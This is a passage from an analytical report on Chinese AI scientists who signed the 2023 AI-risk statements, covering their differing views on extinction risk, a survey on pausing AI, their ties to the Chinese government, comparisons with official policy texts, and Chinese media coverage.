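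None of these six is known to have given a probability of extinction. Sanders asked Zeng whether Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Zeng answered "I should agree", which is hard to interpret, and went on to talk about superintelligence without giving a number. He said he and Xue had both supported the 2025 statement on superintelligence, so the two were willing to oppose its development without publicly agreeing on how likely it was to kill everyone.

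### Researchers who put other problems first

The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American research institute, pointed out that scientists everywhere disagree about extinction risk. Chinese scientists are also divided, but the two camps are closer than one might expect.

Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua professor who helped start AI research there in 1978, is the best example of someone who puts present faults first. Logogram's newsletter essay *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* traces his views over several years. Even before ChatGPT, he called AI's unreliability an immediate worry rather than a long-term one. In 2022 he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots became about as intelligent as humans, but had already lost control of very rudimentary ones. He considered deepfake fraud a serious present danger but dismissed the risk of people using AI to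 create weapons.

Zhang Bo kept to this emphasis after the 2023 statements were signed. When he opened the Hong Kong forum in December, he spoke about models that make things up and fail in unexpected ways, according to Concordia AI. His solution was a "third generation" of AI that would combine two earlier approaches. Early systems used rules that experts wrote by hand, which made them rigid, and current ones learn from data, which makes them unreliable and opaque. This is a research programme for better technology, and it would be worth pursuing even without any concern about extinction.

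But Zhang Bo didn't dismiss extreme risks. Logogram reports that he also warned of catastrophic consequences if AI develops "subjective consciousness", and said that people will lose control of machines that surpass them in intelligence. He and Zeng both observed that current AI is unreliable and doesn't understand what it is doing. From this, Zhang Bo inferred that it will cause accidents and fraud, and Zeng that it might kill everyone. Their difference depends on how much power people will give to systems they know to be unreliable. Zhang Bo is probably right about most current uses, but Zeng is worried about a few of them, such as weapons.

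Zhang Bo is chief scientist of RealAI, which sells protection for AI systems. His emphasis on present faults suits the company's business, much as an emphasis on long-term risks suits Zeng's institutes.

Yao Xu and Zhang Ao, two researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai (not the signatories Yao and Zhang), disagreed with Zeng more directly. In *Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they wrote that existential risk depends on AGI or superintelligence, and that both still face obstacles. They added that AI systems with the wrong objectives had already caused problems with algorithms and jobs. If they are right, Zeng's near-term route to extinction doesn't exist. They did not dismiss the risk, however, and recommended international cooperation on AI safety.

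Logogram lists Huang Tiejun, who led BAAI in 2023, among the signatories of the Pause letter, although he later argued for faster defences instead of slower progress. In June 2023 he told the Beijing conference that people would find it difficult to control something more intelligent than they are. He also said that they knew too little about building safe AI to close the discussion, as Concordia AI reported.

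In mid-2025 Huang told an interviewer that nobody should blunt a spear because it is too sharp, and that people should build a stronger shield instead. He didn't renounce the letter, and credited it with delaying OpenAI's GPT-5, a claim Logogram reasonably calls implausible. His argument requires defenses to be ready before dangerous AI arrives. Huang has long expected human-level AI in about 2045, which leaves plenty of time to build them, but Yao's remark that AGI is arriving early suggests there may be less. According to Logogram, Huang's own institution, BAAI, has not published much safety research.

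Public opposition to worrying about AI came more from business and economics than from laboratories. The entrepreneur Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 thought in 2023 that it was too early to worry. The Jamestown Foundation, another American research institute, describes a group of Chinese "accelerationist" advisers who see AI as a remedy for the country's economic problems. One of its examples is Ji Mo, an economist at DBS Bank, who said AI could partly offset the effects of an ageing population. Someone could accept this argument about AI's benefits and still think that extinction is possible.

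The public record probably understates how many Chinese researchers thought talk of extinction was premature. People who dismiss the idea have little reason to write essays about it, and nobody asks them to sign a statement denying the risk. Politics may also affect what researchers say publicly. Logogram notes that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party's guidelines but can speak quite freely where top leaders have not settled on a view.

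### The survey of 566 people

After the Pause letter appeared, Zeng and three colleagues at two institutes he directed put an anonymous survey online, which could reach people who would never sign a public statement. By 4 April 2023 they had 566 responses from most of China's provinces. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance published the results as percentages, from which the numbers of people in this table are calculated.

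| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 27.39% | 155 |
| Pause all research on large models for six months | 5.65% | 32 |
| Do not pause | 30.57% | 173 |
| A pause would not be effective | 29.51% | 167 |
| Unexplained remainder | 6.88% | 39 |

Supporters and opponents of a pause were nearly tied, but another 167 people thought that a pause would not work. Together with the opponents, they made up about 60 percent of the total.

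People who built large models were more sceptical. Zeng and colleagues wrote in one passage that 45.71 percent of them opposed the pause, and in another that they made up 45.71 percent of its opponents. Only the first can be right, because no whole number of the 173 opponents gives 45.71 percent. That figure and the 81.43 percent reported elsewhere for the same group both fit a group of 70 people, of whom 32 would have opposed the pause. Seventy people is a small sample of China's large-model developers, but it is more direct evidence about them than the signatures are.

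The respondents agreed much more about regulation. Nearly 91 percent wanted a mandatory ethics, safety and governance framework for every large model used in social services, as did about 83 percent of those who opposed the pause. Zeng and colleagues called this a consensus, and it may be one, but the question was easy to agree with because it left out what the framework would contain and who would pay for it. Eighty-six percent of respondents also expected large models to have a positive effect on society.

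The published results do not include a question about extinction. Some supporters of a pause wrote about loss of control, threats to human existence and the destruction of the world, but others wrote about unemployment or misuse. Some opponents and doubters thought that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, that a real stop was impossible, or that the call for one was "just a show". A few said that large models were overrated and that worrying about them was meaningless. These last answers, which are anonymous, are the clearest rejection of extinction talk from China in the spring of 2023.

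The survey's main weakness is that respondents chose whether to take part. Zeng and colleagues didn't explain how they found them, and 92 percent already knew about giant AI models, which was surely not true of the whole country. People who follow a centre for AI ethics may worry more than average, while people who use chatbots every day may like them more, so it is hard to say which way the sample is biased. Zeng had also signed the letter he was asking about.

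The write-up has at least one other numerical error. It reports that 0.15 percent of participants held one opinion, which is less than one person. Its percentages, given to two decimal places, therefore look more precise than they are.

### How representative were the signatories?

The signatories appear to have been more worried than most of their colleagues, but other senior Chinese researchers shared their concern. Concordia AI reached a similar view in its two reports on AI safety in China. In October 2023 it wrote that expert discussion of frontier risks had become more mainstream that year, after a period when only a few people raised them. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), published in May 2024, it described the experts who agreed on red lines with foreign colleagues as "a small but influential group". Wasil and Durgin also wrote of an influential minority, and the Carnegie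 Endowment (2025) traced China's interest in AI safety to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s.

Concordia AI has an interest in this question, since it hosts many of the discussions that it counts as signs of growing concern. The panellists in Hong Kong, for example, agreed that people could not ignore frontier risks even if these were speculative, but anyone who disagreed was unlikely to be on a panel about frontier safety. To its credit, Concordia AI still called the group small.

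Some of the evidence comes from people who did not sign the statements. Gao Wen, a member of one of China's national academies, wrote in late 2023 that AGI could lead to the "extinction of humanity". Robin Li, the head of Baidu, had called in May for preventing a loss of control over advanced AI. Concordia AI knew of no earlier public warning of this kind from the head of a major Chinese technology company. These remarks show that the idea was respectable among senior people, but they are weak evidence of what thousands of ordinary researchers thought.

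The topics those researchers worked on are better evidence. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers per month on the safety of frontier models in the six months before its 2024 report, up from six per month before that. However, only 11 research groups met its standard of having a senior author with at least three such papers. Many of the papers were on topics such as watermarks or tricking chatbots into breaking their rules, which researchers can study without worrying about extinction.

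Later opinion data is mostly about the public. Concordia AI found only one relevant new poll in the six months to May 2024, conducted in March by the Shanghai news outlet The Paper. In it, 63 percent agreed that AI's continued development might lead to "loss of control", a term the poll did not make clear. More than two thirds of the respondents were under 35. *The State of AI Safety in China* warned that the polls were of poor quality, but concluded that the public seemed to think that AI could cause extinction but that people could control the risk.

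That combination may explain why people who accept the risk in a survey don't seem very alarmed by it. Bai Guo, a professor at a business school in Shanghai, said in The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* that people find AI useful and feel positive about it. According to the newspaper, even unemployment still feels like a remote danger, so extinction presumably feels more remote. The signatories differed from this public more in doubting that anyone yet knew how to control AI than in thinking it could be dangerous.

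## Did the scientists speak for the Chinese government?

The seven researchers probably did not speak for the Chinese government. There is no evidence that any of them signed on the state's behalf, and the Ditchley statement contains demands that are missing from the main official Chinese texts of 2023. But the seven weren't independent of the state either. They worked at public or state-backed institutions, three of them advised the science ministry, and the four who signed at Ditchley very likely had at least tacit permission to attend.

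### What "speaking for the government" could mean

The question covers four situations that differ quite a lot:

- The scientists represented the state. Officials sent them, told them what to argue for and stood behind the result.
- They had permission. Officials or employers knew about the trip or the signature and did not stop it.
- They advised the state. Ministries asked for their opinions on other occasions, which doesn't settle who decided what they signed on this one.
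- They acted alone, and nobody in authority knew or agreed.

Some of these can be true at the same time. For example, a ministry's adviser can get permission for a trip and then sign a text that nobody in the ministry has read.

A representative of the government would normally appear on a delegation list and defend the official position, including the parts that foreign colleagues dislike. Approval papers would prove that a scientist had permission to take part, but institutions rarely publish them, so the next best evidence is how employers behaved afterwards. Advisory roles are easy to check against committee lists. The best evidence that a scientist acted alone would be a signature that contradicted a settled position of the leadership, or a punishment for signing.

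### Committee seats and employers

The clearest formal tie to the government is a committee that China's Ministry of Science and Technology set up in March 2019 to research policy recommendations on AI governance and find areas for international cooperation. *Translation* (2019), by the American think tank New America, lists seven members. Xue was the chairman, and Zeng and Gao were members. All three were still on the committee in 2023, according to Concordia AI's newsletters from that year.

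A fourth member was Huang Tiejun, whom Logogram lists among the signatories of the Pause letter. So up to four of the ministry's seven advisers on AI governance signed at least one of the 2023 texts. The overlap is large probably because the ministry and the Western organisers were choosing from the same small group in China. Both wanted senior people who had worked on AI ethics or policy and were used to dealing with foreigners.

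Xue also belonged to an older and larger committee. The ministry announced it in November 2017, and its job was to advise on "major deployments" in AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names the 27 members in *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*. None of the other six researchers is among them. CSET found Chinese media reports of only two events that the whole committee attended, so a seat on such a body is weak evidence of influence.

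The ministry doesn't appear to have directed the Chinese participation at Ditchley. Of the four China-based signatories, only Zeng sat on the ministry's governance committee. If the ministry had wanted to send a message through the meeting, the committee's chairman, Xue, would have been the obvious messenger, but he did not sign.

The seven researchers also had a more general tie to the government through their employers. Singer and colleagues explain that university presidents in China are usually Communist Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national objectives. This applies to Tsinghua, where four of the seven worked. Zeng's employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a state body, and Zhang HongJiang's BAAI is state-funded. But nearly every senior AI scientist in China has similar ties, including those who thought talk of extinction was premature, so these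 ties can't explain why these seven signed and others didn't.

Several honours that make the signatories look close to the leadership came after they signed. Xi Jinping's public letter praising Yao's scientific work dates from 2024. Signing therefore did not ruin Yao's standing, but the letter is not evidence that Yao spoke for Xi in October 2023. Similarly, the roles of Yao, Xue and Zeng in the AI safety association that China launched in 2025 do not show that they spoke for the government in 2023.

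China Daily (2024) reported that Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng joined an expert committee of the World Internet Conference in November 2024. China's internet regulator said the committee would help promote the country's perspective on AI governance, according to the South China Morning Post. But membership does not show that a scientist speaks for the Chinese government, since the committee's roughly 170 members included the British computer scientist Wendy Hall.

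### How advice becomes policy

In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes Beijing's process for making AI rules as a "policy funnel". Think tanks, academics and government advisers form one layer, where they propose and discuss options for officials to choose from. Sheehan also found that Chinese regulators were willing to adapt ideas from abroad, from friendly countries and rivals alike.

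Deepfakes are a good example. Face-swap videos caught the Chinese public's attention, and concern spread through the bureaucracy between 2017 and 2020. According to the Carnegie Endowment, regulators took some stopgap measures while asking policy analysts and technical organisations close to the government to explore ways to regulate deepfakes. Rules requiring conspicuous labels on synthetic content followed in 2022. The academics who warned about deepfakes did not become representatives of the state during this process, although the rules presumably reflect some of their warnings.

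Xue gave Bernie Sanders a similar account in April 2026. He said the committee on which he and Zeng worked first wrote general principles, and these were followed by basic laws on data and cybersecurity, then by regulations for particular technologies, such as the 2023 rules on generative AI. This sequence is not entirely accurate, since China's cybersecurity law is older than the committee.

The committee's 2019 principles do seem to have influenced official policy. The committee wanted AI systems to achieve "auditability, supervisability, traceability, and trustworthiness", and it recommended "agile governance". In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for trustworthy technologies "that can be reviewed, monitored, and traced", and for agile governance. In a 2021 document, an advisory body under Xue called for AI always to be under human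 control, and the Initiative has almost the same phrase.

So when a Chinese diplomat and a Ditchley signatory both ask for human control, the diplomat may be repeating the scientist. The scientist may also be repeating the government, because the science ministry had asked for the principles and may have supplied some of the wording. The resemblance shows that the two groups had been working together for years, but it doesn't show which group was leading.

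Chinese experts also publish proposals that the government has not adopted. In August 2023, a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released a model AI law, which Concordia AI described as unofficial. It would require a government permit to research, develop or provide AI products on a "negative list" of the riskiest uses, and applicants would have to show that they could prevent loss of control. Developers of the large models that other products depend on would face a yearly review by a mostly independent body. These requirements are roughly as demanding as those in the Ditchley statement. Scholars at a state institution were evidently allowed to propose strict AI rules in public while the State Council, China's cabinet, was still planning its own law.

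### Did anyone have to approve the trip?

Chinese public universities and institutes normally require staff to get approval for work trips abroad. There is no public record of approval for the Ditchley trip, or of officials checking the statement before the four signed it. Signing the two spring texts took only an online form or an email, so the signatories may not have asked anyone for approval.

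Guest and colleagues assumed that employers might block people from attending such a meeting. They also thought organisers could not keep participants' names secret from governments and should not try. If they are right, Chinese officials either knew about Ditchley or could easily have found out.

Nobody important seems to have objected. Within a week of the statement's release, Zhang Ya-Qin's institute was advertising his role as co-convener on its website, which it would have been unlikely to do if it thought its dean had broken a rule. Tacit permission therefore seems much more likely than defiance. But permission to attend an academic meeting doesn't imply approval of every sentence in the resulting statement, and the people who agreed to the trip may have expected only a few lectures.

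Zeng's appearance at the UN Security Council in July 2023 is better documented. Security Council Report's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a preview from an organisation that follows the Council's work, describes the meeting as a signature event of Britain's month in the presidency. Ambassador Zhang Jun, who spoke for China, thanked Zeng and the other briefer, Jack Clark, co-founder of the American company Anthropic, together for their insights. Zhang thus treated Zeng as an outside expert, as he did Clark. Britain would probably have hesitated to invite a Beijing scientist if the Chinese mission had objected, so Zeng's appearance is again consistent with permission from the Chinese government.

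### The Ditchley statement beside three official texts

Three official texts from 2023 show what the Chinese government was willing to say about AI. The earliest is Zhang Jun's speech to the Security Council on 18 July, which AGORA reproduces in full as *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023).

Xi then announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). The Ditchley meeting opened that day and ended on 20 October, the date on the ministry's English text. The timing is probably a coincidence, because Xi was speaking at a large forum on China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and Beijing must have scheduled that forum long before.

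The third text is the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). China signed the declaration but did not write it alone, so it shows what the Chinese government was willing to accept, not necessarily what it would have proposed.

| Ditchley statement | Zhang Jun's speech (July) | Global AI Governance Initiative (October) | Bletchley Declaration (November) |
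|---|---|---|---|
| AI may pose an existential risk | Impacts may exceed "human cognitive boundaries" | "Unpredictable risks" | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| AI may escape human control | Prevent "risks beyond human control" | AI "always remains under human control" | "Unintended issues of control" |
| AI may help terrorists build weapons of mass destruction | Misuse by terrorists or extremists | Misuse by terrorists, "extreme forces" and criminal groups | Intentional misuse, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology |
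| Compulsory registration of powerful models | None | None | None |
| Independent audits of frontier developers | Testing and evaluation over AI's whole life cycle | Testing and assessment according to risk level | Safety testing and evaluations, with no compulsory audit |
| Red lines and shutdown of all copies | A "stop button at critical moments" | None | None |
| One third of AI research and development on safety | None | None | None |
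| An international coordination process | A central role for the UN | Talks within the UN on an international institution | Existing forums and further summits |

None of the official texts mentions human extinction. The Bletchley Declaration comes closest with "catastrophic", a weaker word. The Foreign Ministry wrote that the governance of AI "bears on the future of humanity", but that phrase is vague. In July 2026, as MIRI noted, Xi spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control", so the official language has since moved closer to the scientists'.

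Human control and malicious use appear in all four texts, and both Chinese texts also mention terrorists. Agreement was easiest on these points, since no government wants terrorists to have better weapons and it is hard to imagine one opposing human control. The overlap would therefore exist whether or not anybody had told the scientists what to write.

Ambassador Zhang Jun's "stop button" is the nearest official equivalent to the shutdown demand. He wanted people to be able to stop AI, and warned against letting it become a "runaway wild horse". But the Ditchley signatories wanted to require that a system be shut down once it crosses a red line, in every country where a copy is running. Zhang did not mention red lines or copies. He also wanted each country to be free to set up a governance system suited to its own conditions, which would be hard to reconcile with a shutdown at another country's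 request.

No official text sets a minimum for safety spending. The Initiative only encourages countries to develop technologies for governing AI, and a government can agree to that without committing to spend anything.

The strongest evidence that the scientists did not speak for the Chinese government is that the Ditchley statement omits the government's complaints and demands about AI. In the Initiative, the Foreign Ministry opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, as well as "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which presumably include American restrictions on chip exports. It also insisted on respect for national sovereignty and equal rights for all countries to develop AI. Zhang Jun accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. A delegate with instructions from Beijing would surely have tried to include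 some of these points in the statement.

The Foreign Ministry and the scientists also differed on open-source AI. The ministry wanted AI technologies available to the public "under open-source terms", whereas the scientists wanted governments to register open-source copies of powerful models and be able to shut them down. A government could do both by allowing most models to be open-source and restricting a few, but one would not expect people who were there to promote the Initiative to ask for such controls.

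Beijing also treated the two texts differently. Five days after Xi announced the Initiative, *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (Zhang Jun, 2023) asked the UN to circulate it as a General Assembly document. No Chinese official is known to have done anything similar for the Ditchley statement.

### Two kinds of registration

Compulsory registration would have been more familiar in Beijing than in Washington, because China already had a register of algorithms. By the autumn of 2023, companies that offered generative AI to the Chinese public had to register with regulators and submit a security review.

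But the Chinese system and the one in the Ditchley statement would cover different models. China's generative AI rules of July 2023 appear to exempt research that is not open to the public, and possibly also tools that a company uses only internally. A laboratory that trained a model to be good at designing pathogens and kept it for its own staff might not have to register it under the Chinese rules, but would under the Ditchley statement, which covers a model's creation. A customer service chatbot with modest abilities and a million users would have to register under the Chinese rules but not under the statement.

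The regulators also wanted to know different things from the scientists. Under the draft standard of October 2023, a company would have to manually check 4,000 items of its training data and find at least 96 percent of them acceptable. It would also have to ask the model 1,000 test questions, with a pass rate of at least 90 percent. A 10 percent failure rate may be tolerable if a failure is a rude or politically awkward answer, but not if it is a working recipe for a biological weapon.

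A less well-known Chinese rule comes closer to what the scientists wanted. In October 2023 the science ministry and nine other departments issued a plan for ethics reviews of research, effective 1 December. For technologies on a special list, authorities must arrange an independent expert review before development begins. The list includes highly autonomous decision-making systems that pose risks to safety or health. Concordia AI thought this category could cover many AI systems, but that the rule's importance would depend on how strictly the authorities enforced it.

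Chinese officials were thus used to the idea that developers should register and submit to review. The signatories were asking for more of the same kind of oversight, aimed at a different danger. This helps explain how a professor in Beijing could sign the statement without seeming to challenge the government, but it doesn't show that the government had asked for the signature.

### Who represented China at Bletchley?

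Wu Zhaohui, who led the Chinese delegation at the Bletchley summit, was a vice-minister at the Ministry of Science and Technology, which Zeng, Xue and Gao advised. *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development*, which the Washington think tank CSIS translated from Chinese, also gives Wu's position in the ministry's Party group.

Wu's speech is an example of representing the government. *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that Wu spoke at the opening plenary and that the delegation wanted a larger voice for developing countries. According to Concordia AI, Wu referred to the Global AI Governance Initiative and asked for AI to remain under human control. The Initiative itself makes both of these requests. The Ditchley statement had come out the day before, but neither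 report mentions any of its distinctive demands in connection with Wu.

At the summit, China joined other countries in promising to work together on AI risks, as the South China Morning Post reported in its headline, *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023). The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the second day, 2 November, about governments and companies working together on tests, lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China or any Chinese company. China said it took part in a ministerial meeting that day, and Britain declined to explain why China was not among the listed participants.

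This statement probably came closer than anything else agreed at Bletchley to the Ditchley demand for outside evaluations. Britain may not have invited China to join it, so China's absence is poor evidence that Beijing rejected what its scientists had just endorsed.

It is still uncertain which Ditchley signatories from China went to Bletchley. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), its list of confirmed attendees, names organisations, not people. Like Concordia AI's list, it includes Zeng's academy but not Tsinghua or BAAI, so Zeng is the most likely of the four to have been there. Britain listed the academy under "Academia and civil society" and China under "Governments", so anyone who came from the academy was not formally part of Wu's delegation.

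### What governments get out of unofficial talks

Many participants in unofficial, or track-two, dialogues have close contacts in government, and a dialogue in which nobody had any would be of little use. Guest and colleagues expected Chinese participants in AI safety dialogues to be closer to their government, on average, than American participants were to theirs. This might limit what the Chinese participants could say and affect how foreigners interpreted them, but Guest and colleagues didn't consider it a reason to leave them out. The Pugwash Conferences had the same imbalance, since Soviet scientists were closer to their government than American scientists were to theirs.

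Western participants have government connections too. Sana Khareghani, who signed at Ditchley, had been head of the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, according to CHAI. A signature from someone with such connections is probably weak evidence of a government's views, whether British or Chinese, although the Chinese state has more ways to punish an academic for signing.

Participants in unofficial talks can tell officials at home what worries the other side, or pass on a message from those officials. Zeng could easily have reported back through the ministry's committee. If Beijing wanted to send a message, Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, was a better channel than Ditchley. Singer and colleagues describe a long-standing dialogue on AI and national security between her centre at Tsinghua and American think tanks.

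A government can also use unofficial talks to test an idea it is not ready to propose. It can let its scholars propose the idea, then disown them if the reaction is bad. International shutdown of dangerous AI would have been a suitable idea to test, since Zhang Jun had mentioned a stop button in July without giving details. But most of the Ditchley policies had already appeared in Western papers, and nothing suggests that anyone in Beijing ordered a test. Officials could still have learned from the talks, for example, that prominent American and British scientists were willing to sign the same text as Yao.

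Or the talks may let the government look responsible while its policy stays the same. This use would be the hardest to detect, because the scientists could be entirely sincere. Singer and colleagues think the state later backed a Chinese AI safety association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. If the government tolerated the Ditchley talks for a similar reason, it got what it wanted when the scientists' names appeared, whether or not it ever read the recommendations.

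The history of Pugwash suggests that scientists can want their country to do well and also sincerely fear a technology. Historians whom Guest and colleagues quote found that national loyalties "proved impossible to relinquish", but that the organisers' ideal of setting them aside still helped to keep some goodwill alive when relations between the blocs were at their worst. Guest and colleagues concluded that participants should know how little influence the others may have. A Western signatory who took Yao's signature as a promise from the Chinese government would have been disappointed, and might then have blamed Yao.

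### The sceptical reading

A sceptic would call most of these distinctions naive, because the Party controls the universities, the state pays the salaries, and nobody in Yao's position signs a political statement abroad if the authorities object. On this view, it hardly matters whether Beijing wrote the text, because Beijing gained a reputation for responsibility without giving anything up and could ignore the demands, since it had never made them.

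This view became prominent in Washington in April 2026, when Sanders invited Xue and Zeng to speak about AI risk. Fox News called them "Chinese AI governance officials", citing Tsinghua's funding and Xue's chairmanship of the science ministry's committee. According to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026), Sanders replied that if President Trump could sit down with Xi, American scientists could sit down with Chinese ones. That is a good argument for talking to Xue and Zeng, but it doesn't answer the charge, because it would apply equally if they were officials.

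Calling Xue and Zeng "officials" misdescribes their jobs. Xue is a professor who chairs an advisory committee, which can recommend rules but not issue them. Their remarks at the event are more mixed evidence of their independence. When Sanders asked what China was doing to regulate AI, Xue gave a favourable account, much like one a government spokesman might give, though he conceded "weaknesses and problems here and there". According to the transcript in Pekingnology, Zeng said that the world needs scientists who "keep a very independent role" and tell the truth, but this is weak evidence because he would probably have said it whether or not he was independent.

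The better reply to the sceptic is that no text the scientists could have signed would count against the theory. If they agree with the government, the sceptic can say that it controls them, and if they go further, the sceptic can say that it is using them to make deniable proposals. The narrower claim that they were delivering Beijing's position can be tested, and the evidence is against it. They asked for things that Beijing had not asked for and left out the things it cared about most.

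As far as anyone can tell, signing did not take much courage. The Chinese leadership had no settled position on extinction risk in 2023 for the scientists to contradict, and none of the four texts criticises a Chinese policy or company by name. The riskiest passage for the scientists was the October paper's warning about surveillance, which named no country. Nobody outside China knows whether they would have signed a text that named China.

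## How did media in China treat the statements and their signatories?

Media in China mostly treated the 2023 texts as foreign news or as an argument for regulation, and seldom named the Chinese signatories. The clearest exception in a Chinese-language newspaper is a Shanghai interview with Zeng. The website of Zhang Ya-Qin's own institute is the only mainland outlet known to have published the Ditchley statement at the time. Only 17 relevant items are known, 12 of them only in English, so they are weak evidence of what most Chinese readers saw.

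### Who publishes, and for whom

Central Party and state outlets carry the most political weight. Xinhua is the state news agency, and other papers reprint its reports. People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper and the parent of the Global Times, which has separate Chinese and English editions. China Daily is a state-run English-language paper aimed mainly at foreigners. Science and Technology Daily belongs to the science ministry, and Wen Hui Bao belongs to Shanghai's state-owned newspaper group. Commercial sites, such as 36Kr, which covers start-ups, depend on readers and advertisers but must follow the same censorship rules.

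Universities and institutes publish on their own websites and through public accounts on WeChat, China's dominant messaging app, and these channels often share text. For example, the article that Tsinghua AIR posted about the 2024 Venice meeting came from the WeChat account of the Safe AI Forum, which organised the meeting, so counting both posts would count one announcement twice.

Hong Kong's press works under a different legal system from the mainland's, and mainland readers can't easily access much of it. The South China Morning Post's interviews with signatories of the Pause letter are therefore poor evidence of what people in Beijing read.

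The English editions of state papers have a similar problem, because they show what state editors were willing to tell foreigners, which may well include views that make China look responsible. The same editors could have told readers in China something different or nothing at all.

### The Pause letter in the state press

On 3 April 2023, China Daily's *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) backed the Pause letter outright. The unsigned opinion piece called a pause "the only way" to prevent advanced AI systems from becoming uncontrollable, a stronger claim than any Zeng made to Wen Hui Bao. It mentioned "potential risks to human survival" and named two signatories, Elon Musk and Stuart Russell, but none from China.

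According to the photo caption above the same item, leading Chinese technology companies said on Thursday, 30 March, that they did not want a pause or slowdown in "game-changing GPT-4 technology" and promised instead to work harder on responsible AI. China Daily did not name the companies, but Zhou Hongyi of Qihoo 360 may have spoken for one of them.

The companies' objection is a little odd, since Zhou estimated that no Chinese laboratory was close to training a model that the pause would have covered. They may have feared that a pause abroad would make Chinese regulators stricter with the models they were already building, or they may just have been answering a journalist's loosely worded question about GPT-4. Their refusal fits the answers that large-model developers gave in Zeng's survey. But the caption names no company, so it doesn't show how widespread the refusal was.

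The mismatch between the caption and the opinion suggests that Beijing had not given editors an official position on the letter, or at least that nobody at China Daily was enforcing one.

Ten days later, the science ministry's newspaper took a similar view. In *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, Gong (2023) wrote that the letter was imperfect but right in spirit, and called for more attention to AI laws before it was too late. Gong reported the criticism that the letter focused too much on hypothetical and long-term risks, but drew much of the article's argument from the letter's supporters. OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems. Gong replied that this point "is NOW", repeating the Pause letter's response to the same passage.

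Every person Gong named was foreign, and the quotations came from outlets such as TIME and Reuters, so Gong may not have known that anyone in China had signed. Gong also wrote of "potential and unpredictable risks to human survival" from "cutting-edge technology", almost the same words China Daily had used. One writer may have borrowed from the other, or both from an earlier Chinese text, so the two pieces may not be independent signs of concern about human survival.

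In May, an English-language note from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance presented the letter only through Russell and did not mention its Chinese supporters. Russell recalled asking Microsoft whether its system was pursuing goals of its own and being told, "We haven't the faintest idea."

### A full page in Shanghai

The best evidence of what domestic readers saw is a full-page interview with Zeng in Wen Hui Bao on 12 May. In it, Shen told readers plainly that a Chinese scientist was among the signatories, and Zeng had plenty of space to explain why.

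A longer article by Shen on the same page gave more space to people who were less alarmed. Liang Zheng, deputy head of Xue's institute at Tsinghua, acknowledged that AI was moving unusually fast but saw no need for excessive worry. Carmakers had fitted brakes before cars sold in large numbers, he said, and engineers were still adding safety features such as airbags a century later. He thought China's draft rules of 11 April already restrained generative AI, since they required reliable training data, disclosure of AI-generated content and liability for harm.

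Shen's other main expert, Zhang Weiqiang, worked for RealAI, as did Zhang Bo. Zhang Weiqiang attributed chatbots' false answers to technical defects, not to self-awareness. He also described the company's system for recognising AI-generated content, so this part of the article reads a bit like an advertisement.

Shen's interpretation of the letter is also questionable. Shen concluded that the signatories were worried about AI dissolving the meaning of human existence and breaking down social relations, not about it overtaking human intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the questions Shen had just quoted from the letter, about nonhuman minds that might replace people and about losing control of civilisation. It's a better description of Zeng, who didn't think current AI was intelligent at all.

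Human extinction comes up only through a story by the science fiction writer Liu Cixin, in which humanity dies out because people never make mistakes. In a note, the editors did ask whether people might be a transitional stage in the evolution of silicon-based intelligence. But a reader of the whole page would probably have concluded that regulation and better software could handle the problem, even though a respected Chinese scientist wanted a pause.

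### The Extinction statement and its foreign names

TechNode is the only mainland outlet known to have named Chinese signatories of the Extinction statement in a news report within days of the statement's release. Two of the report's four sentences are about them. TechNode repeated the warning of extinction without comment, as ordinary technology news. However, the site was in English and had a specialised audience.

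Other coverage introduced the statement through foreign figures. *AI poses 'extinction' risk, say experts* (2023), a report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, opened with industry chiefs and Sam Altman. On 3 June, Fortune China, the Chinese edition of the American business magazine, published a translation of an article by Bove (2023) above the English original. The translation uses 灭绝风险, "extinction risk", so a business magazine could evidently print the phrase in Chinese.

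Bove named Altman, Hinton and Bengio as signatories but nobody from China. The English text also includes Hinton's reason for not signing the Pause letter, that "if people in America stop, people in China wouldn't". A reader who had not heard of Zeng or Zhang Ya-Qin could easily have concluded that only Westerners were worried. Bove probably named no Chinese signatories because the article was for an American magazine and Altman was far more famous than anyone at Tsinghua.

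The Global Times treated the subject more sympathetically on 4 June, when its English edition printed Zeng's defence of both spring texts. According to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, the newspaper's headline was "Global AI regulations needed urgently to ensure future human safety". The headline emphasised regulation, but Zeng spent more of the essay on how AI might threaten human survival. He defended the signatories but did not state outright that he was one of them.

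Around the time of the Extinction statement, Xinhua reported that Xi Jinping wanted to modernise China's national security system faster, including better guardrails for AI and online data, according to Deborah Yao (2023). *China, the West's AI Adversary, Joins Call for AI Oversight*, her article in a Western trade publication, combined this report and the statement into one story about China joining the call. The two events were separate, as Xi's concern was national security and the Chinese academics had signed as individuals.

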